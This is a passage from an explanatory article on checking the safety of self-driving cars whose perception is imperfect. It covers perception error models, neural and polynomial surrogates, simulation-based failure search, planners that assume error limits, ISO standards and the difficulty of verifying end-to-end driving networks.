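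The quadcopter could hover while it took another measurement. A car in traffic can't wait in place, but it can slow down. Slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second cuts the stopping distance from 25 metres to 6.25 and leaves more time for further images. Slowing gently is a suitable response to an early sign such as thickening fog, because a false alarm then does little harm, but it is not enough when an obstacle is already within stopping distance.

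Asking a person for help takes even longer, and it works only if that person is paying attention, which the operator in the Tempe crash was not doing.

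## What is done for full-scale road vehicles?

The proofs for braking cars, taxiing aircraft and small racing cars are hard to extend to a full-scale road vehicle, which may combine cameras, lidar and radar, track objects over time and share the road with dozens of other road users. Twenty road users, each with two position coordinates, a speed and a heading, add 80 variables to the state. Dividing each variable into only ten ranges gives 10^80 combinations. Tracking also makes the estimate depend on earlier frames, but Mitra and colleagues note that many verification methods model perception as a response to a single image. With several sensors, a sensor surrogate must also produce images and scans that are consistent with the same scene.

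Developers therefore rely heavily on simulation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes it as one of the industry's most common and cost-effective ways of evaluating autonomous vehicles. Surrogates are useful in simulation too, but mainly to reduce the computation that the tests require.

### Perception error models

A perception error model is an output surrogate for simulation. It turns the simulator's list of true objects, W, into a list, W̃, like the one the real sensors and perception software would report. It may leave out a pedestrian, shift a car by two metres or report a cyclist half a second late. The driving software then reacts to W̃, so the simulator doesn't have to produce images or scans.

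In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to Apollo, the driving system for which they had earlier written error models by hand.

1. They replayed the 1,000 nuScenes drives, which have labels for the true objects twice a second, through Apollo's perception software.
2. They matched each reported object to a true one no more than 10 metres away.
3. They sorted the results by the object's position and by how much of it was visible. The position grid has 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and there are four levels of visibility.
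4. For each combination, they fitted a two-state Markov chain for detections and misses, and a normal distribution for the errors in distance and direction.

Each combination needs seven numbers. Out to 100 metres, there would be 480 combinations and 3,360 numbers to estimate, and some combinations contain few or no objects. The researchers therefore pulled each estimate towards those of the neighbouring grid cells, most strongly where data were scarce.

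The Markov chain allows misses to last for several frames, but the model draws a new position error at every step. If the real software places a pedestrian three metres too far away for two seconds, the model may instead make the pedestrian's reported position jump back and forth. The matching rule also affects the result. A report nine metres from a pedestrian counts as a detection with a large error under a 10-metre limit, but would count as a miss under a 2-metre limit.

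### A camera and a lidar in the same traffic

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model for the front camera, one for the lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. Apollo then drove 500 simulated runs with each model in each of three scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which the researchers consider as severe as a collision. The figures are from the preprint version, *PEM* (2023).

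| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slow vehicle drives ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model failed in the pedestrian scenario because its position errors kept Apollo from recognising that a collision was coming. Detection rates alone would not have predicted this result, since the camera's and lidar's rates were similar in that scenario, and straight ahead the camera's rate fell more slowly with distance than the lidar's. With the camera model, the third scenario was safer than the first because Apollo drove more slowly with two obstacles ahead.

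Standard accuracy metrics can also hide such differences. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the reported and true boxes by the total area they cover. If a reported box is 4 metres long and 1 metre too close, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score is the same if the box is 1 metre too far away, which is more dangerous for a car that has to brake. Piazzoni and colleagues add that common metrics leave out how long an error lasts and whether the object matters to the car's route. Even a metric that included both could not establish whether a vehicle is safe, because an error that one planner handles safely may cause another to crash.

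The results come from simulated driving with one version of Apollo and one front camera, so they don't show that a real camera-only car would hit 99% of pedestrians. The researchers define an error model as valid if it makes the vehicle behave as it would with the real perception system, and they note that checking this for a model fitted to real data would require physical tests.

The models also never report an object that isn't there, so the simulations can't show how often such false detections would make the car brake. A more recent lidar surrogate for traffic simulators, in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025), has the same limitation. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a perception surrogate differently, by adding chosen errors to its output. Such a test can show how an error would affect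 the vehicle, but not how often the error occurs.

### Imitating a detector from a few variables

In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues at Five AI, a company developing self-driving technology, trained a small neural network to imitate a lidar detector, instead of using a grid of counted errors. For each object, the network receives a few variables that the researchers expected to matter, including the object's position, orientation and size, and how much of it is hidden. It returns a probability of detection and a normal distribution for the reported position, from which the simulation draws at random.

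In the first experiment, a simulated car follows a fast vehicle that suddenly changes lane and reveals a parked car. The same planner runs with the detector PIXOR and with several replacements for it.

| Source of object positions | Hardest braking, as a share of maximum | Time of hardest braking | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR on simulated lidar scans | 100% | 13.5 s | 1.644 s |
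| Neural surrogate | 100% | 13.5 s | 0.087 s |
| Simple model of misses, exact positions | 52% | 15.8 s | 0.083 s |
| Random errors in position and speed, no misses | 38% | 19.0 s | 0.023 s |
| True positions | 9% | 19.9 s | 0.022 s |

The neural surrogate ran about 20 times as fast as the full simulation and reproduced the emergency braking. Adding random position errors did not reproduce the braking, because the car braked hard only after the detector had missed the parked car for a while. The speed-up is for a CPU, and Sadeghi and colleagues point out that detectors usually run much faster on GPUs.

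The second experiment used a different detector, CenterPoint, and far longer drives through towns and on motorways.

| Result | CenterPoint | Neural surrogate | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average share of the route completed | 81.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |

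The surrogate is clearly much better than assuming perfect perception, which would have missed more than half of the vehicle collisions. But the close match between 60 and 63 collisions slightly overstates the surrogate's accuracy. The car completed more of its routes with the surrogate, so it had about 8% fewer vehicle collisions for the same share of route, and the median time between collisions was 50% longer.

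False detections explain part of the difference. CenterPoint sometimes mistook street furniture for an obstacle, which disrupted the planning, whereas the surrogate can only report objects that exist. The omission is considerable, since about one in six of PIXOR's detections on the test data was false. Both experiments also compare the surrogate with a detector in the same simulator, so they don't show how closely either matches a lidar on the road.

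### Replacing the whole vehicle with a polynomial

*GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) replaces the vehicle's controller and motion, as well as its perception, with a surrogate. In one example, a robot drives between rows of crops, and its state consists of its heading and its distance from the middle. GAS builds the surrogate in three steps.

1. It chooses 121 true states and produces 350 simulated images for each, with different crops and lighting. The robot's network processes all 42,350 images.
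2. It fits polynomials that give the mean μ(s) and spread σ(s) of the network's estimates for any state s. A simulated estimate is then ŝ = μ(s) + σ(s)·n, where n is a random draw from a standard normal distribution.
3. It fits another polynomial that calculates the next state directly from s and n. With two state variables, two random numbers and terms up to the fourth degree, this polynomial has 70 terms.

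Developers can then simulate 10,000 vehicles by evaluating the polynomial repeatedly, without any more images.

| System | Original simulation | GAS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop robot | 19.5 hours | 8.5 hours | 2.3 times |
| Car on a straight road | 6.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.1 times |
| Car on a curved road | 6.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.1 times |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, lookup table | 8.0 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 7.3 times |
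| Aircraft collision avoidance, neural network | 10.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 8.9 times |

The two aircraft, which have no perception network to replace, account for much of the published average speed-up of 3.7 times. With a camera, GAS is only about twice as fast, because it spends nearly all its time producing and processing the images in step 1. Developers save much more time when they change only the controller, because they can reuse the perception model and repeat the analysis within seconds.

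The estimated probability of staying safe was typically off by 0.001 for the two cars and 0.004 for the crop robot. These errors are small enough for comparing two designs, but if the true risk of failure is 0.001, an error of 0.001 is as large as the risk. Some other results were less accurate. For example, on the straight road, the car's average distance from the lane centre after 100 steps was 0.16 metres with GAS and 0.08 metres in the original simulation.

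GAS also becomes impractical when the state has many variables. With 80 state variables, a full fourth-degree polynomial would have about 1.9 million terms, even before adding random numbers. Leaving out terms that combine several variables reduces this number but also reduces accuracy. The number of images becomes impractical with far fewer variables, since a grid with 11 values for each of four variables would require 5.1 million images.

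None of these surrogates can support a proof, because they are designed to reproduce typical errors, not to include every error the real system could make. Joshi and colleagues state that the GAS estimate can be higher or lower than the original simulation's, so it isn't a conservative bound. In the published version, they present GAS as a way to speed up safety testing in simulation. Like perception error models, it can help developers find faults, compare designs and estimate risks.

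### Searching for failures with the real software

Developers can also run the real perception software on simulated images and search for failures. Mitra and colleagues describe two tools for this, the Scenic language and the open-source toolkit VerifAI. Engineers use Scenic to specify a probability distribution over situations, including where cars are parked and when a pedestrian steps out. VerifAI then searches these situations for violations of a safety property. Engineers have used both tools on a full-scale autonomous vehicle, in simulation and on the road.

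The search is slow because a single long simulation can take hours or days. Yalcinkaya and colleagues save time by dividing a long scenario into smaller ones, which they simulate in parallel and then combine.

Dreossi and colleagues use a surrogate to decide where to look for failures in the real network. They replace the network with a simpler function and calculate in which situations a wrong output could make a safe run unsafe. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop. It will hit an obstacle that appears 10 metres ahead whatever the network outputs, and failing to detect an obstacle in a distant lane does no harm. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the outcome depends on perception, so they concentrate the search on images from situations like this. According to the survey, the method worked on driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters.

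A failure found in this way is a real error of the network, but on a synthetic image. If the search finds nothing, the vehicle may still be unsafe. VerifAI can also estimate the probability of a failure by random sampling. As with conformal bounds, the estimate can be too low if dangerous conditions are more common on the road than in the simulated scenes.

### Planners that assume limited errors

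Other proofs cover only the planner or controller and assume that perception errors stay within a limit.

Mitra and colleagues describe several such methods, including control barrier functions, which assign each state a number that the controller must keep from falling below zero. For a car approaching an obstacle, this number could be

b = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. If the estimate d̂ may be wrong by up to ε metres, the controller has to keep d̂ − ε − v²/(2a) at or above zero. If the car needs 25 metres to stop and ε = 2 metres, it must brake fully by the time the estimate reaches 27 metres.

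Other researchers check safety during the drive. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Althoff and colleagues that re-verifies the vehicle's behaviour in each traffic situation, assuming that perception noise has an upper bound. Another method in the survey trains a controller from images and blocks unsafe actions, assuming that a detector locates every safety-relevant object to within a distance ε.

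All these proofs assume an error limit without proving it, and missed objects are the hardest part to prove. An undetected car has no estimated position, so a limit of two metres on position errors doesn't cover it. On the test data of Sadeghi and colleagues, PIXOR found only 48% of the objects within 50 metres. The developer must therefore also show that perception detects every relevant object early enough, which brings back the coverage problem. A probabilistic limit is easier to justify but gives a weaker result. In one study that the survey describes, researchers used conformal prediction to guarantee safety with a probability of 75% for a simulated racing car with noisy lidar data.

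### What the standards ask for

Developers combine evidence from such tests and analyses in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. ISO 21448 requires them to use verification and validation to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds a framework for AI components. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), this framework recommends deriving safety requirements from sources such as a definition of the possible inputs and the weaknesses found in operation.

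According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to generate artificial edge cases to find gaps in the training data and the model. But the standard does not specify how to verify and measure the results, so either a proof with a surrogate or a large set of simulated tests could form part of the evidence. Another general standard, ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) dates it to 2025.

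ISO/DIS 11010-2, a draft standard dated 9 December 2025, proposes a classification for models of cameras, lidars, radars and ultrasonic sensors (ISO, 2025). It distinguishes four ways of building a model.

| Type | How the model produces its output |
|---|---|
| Ideal | Reports the ground truth |
| Statistical | Uses statistics of measured sensor data |
| Phenomenological | Starts from the ideal output and adds known effects, such as hidden objects or poor visibility in fog |
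| Physical | Applies formulas for the sensor's physics, for example by tracing rays of light |

Each model also receives a five-part number that encodes its input, how much of the signal's path it includes, its type, how it represents the sensor's own processing, and its output. An ideal model that turns one list of objects into another is 1/3/1/1/1. The error models by Piazzoni and colleagues would probably be 1/3/2/1/1, because they differ only in being statistical.

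These numbers make it easier for companies to compare and exchange models, but they don't measure accuracy. A model fitted to 20 drives could have the same number as one fitted to 20,000. The draft says the necessary accuracy depends on the simulation's purpose, and it leaves the choice of class to the user or to other standards and regulations. A manufacturer that follows the draft would still have to show separately that its sensor model is good enough for a safety claim.

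### Networks that drive from camera to command

An output surrogate needs a perception component whose estimates engineers can compare with the ground truth, and some of the newest driving systems no longer have one. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a shift from separate modules for perception, prediction and planning to end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving actions. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Rivian and NVIDIA have also presented end-to-end systems, and several manufacturers planned to introduce supervised versions from 2026.

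If a network outputs only steering and acceleration, it has no separate perception output for M(s) to describe. Engineers could instead give each state a set of possible commands, but this set would have to cover driving decisions as well as perception errors. With a stopped car 20 metres ahead, the network might brake or steer around it, depending on the other lane and the route. The state must therefore include the stopped car, the other lane and the route, or the set becomes so wide that no proof succeeds. Developers also keep retraining such networks on new data from their fleets, and each new version could need a new set. Newer versions of Tesla's software use several seconds of driving history, so the command doesn't depend on the current state alone.

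Some end-to-end systems still expose intermediate results, such as the positions of other vehicles. An output surrogate for these positions is useful only if the rest of the network uses no other information from the cameras. If the planning part also receives other internal signals, the car can act unsafely even when every exposed position is correct.

Safety standards are also hard to apply to end-to-end networks. Ghalan and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults, assigns requirements to components whose possible failures engineers can list. The best end-to-end networks are the ones whose failures are hardest to list. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore recommends run-time mechanisms that monitor or constrain the network. A mechanism that checks whether a planned path is clear needs its own estimate of where the obstacles are,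 and an output surrogate could describe the errors in that estimate.

Sensor surrogates still work in principle, because they keep the whole network in the analysis. Ghalan and colleagues tried this with four small end-to-end steering networks on two simulated roads. At fixed positions along each road, they rendered one image in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

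x(r) = x_clear + r·(x_bad − x_clear)

where r runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). A verifier calculated how far the steering could deviate for any r, and the researchers averaged the deviation along the road. The car has 0.668 metres of room on each side of its lane. At about 9 metres per second, a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees uses this up in 1.85 seconds, so they set the limit there.

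In 10 of the 12 cases with fog, darkness or low sun, the verifier's verdict matched the simulated drives. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the verifier did not certify it, because the proof allows the strength of the disturbance to vary from one position to the next. The researchers chose the 1.85 seconds using drives on one of the two roads, so the six matches on that road aren't an independent test.

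Two matches on the other road have a different problem. A network trained only in clear conditions left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog, but its average steering deviation at that strength was only 69% of the limit. The verifier rejected it because the deviation reached 101% at r = 0.41, a strength not included in the driving tests. The result for low sun was similar, with 37% at full strength and 187% at r = 0.60. In both cases, the network was therefore within the limit at full strength, even though it failed when driven in those conditions. One possible reason is that errors to the left and right cancel out in an average over the whole road. Another is that the images come from fixed positions along the route, so the analysis doesn't include what the camera captures once the car starts to drift.
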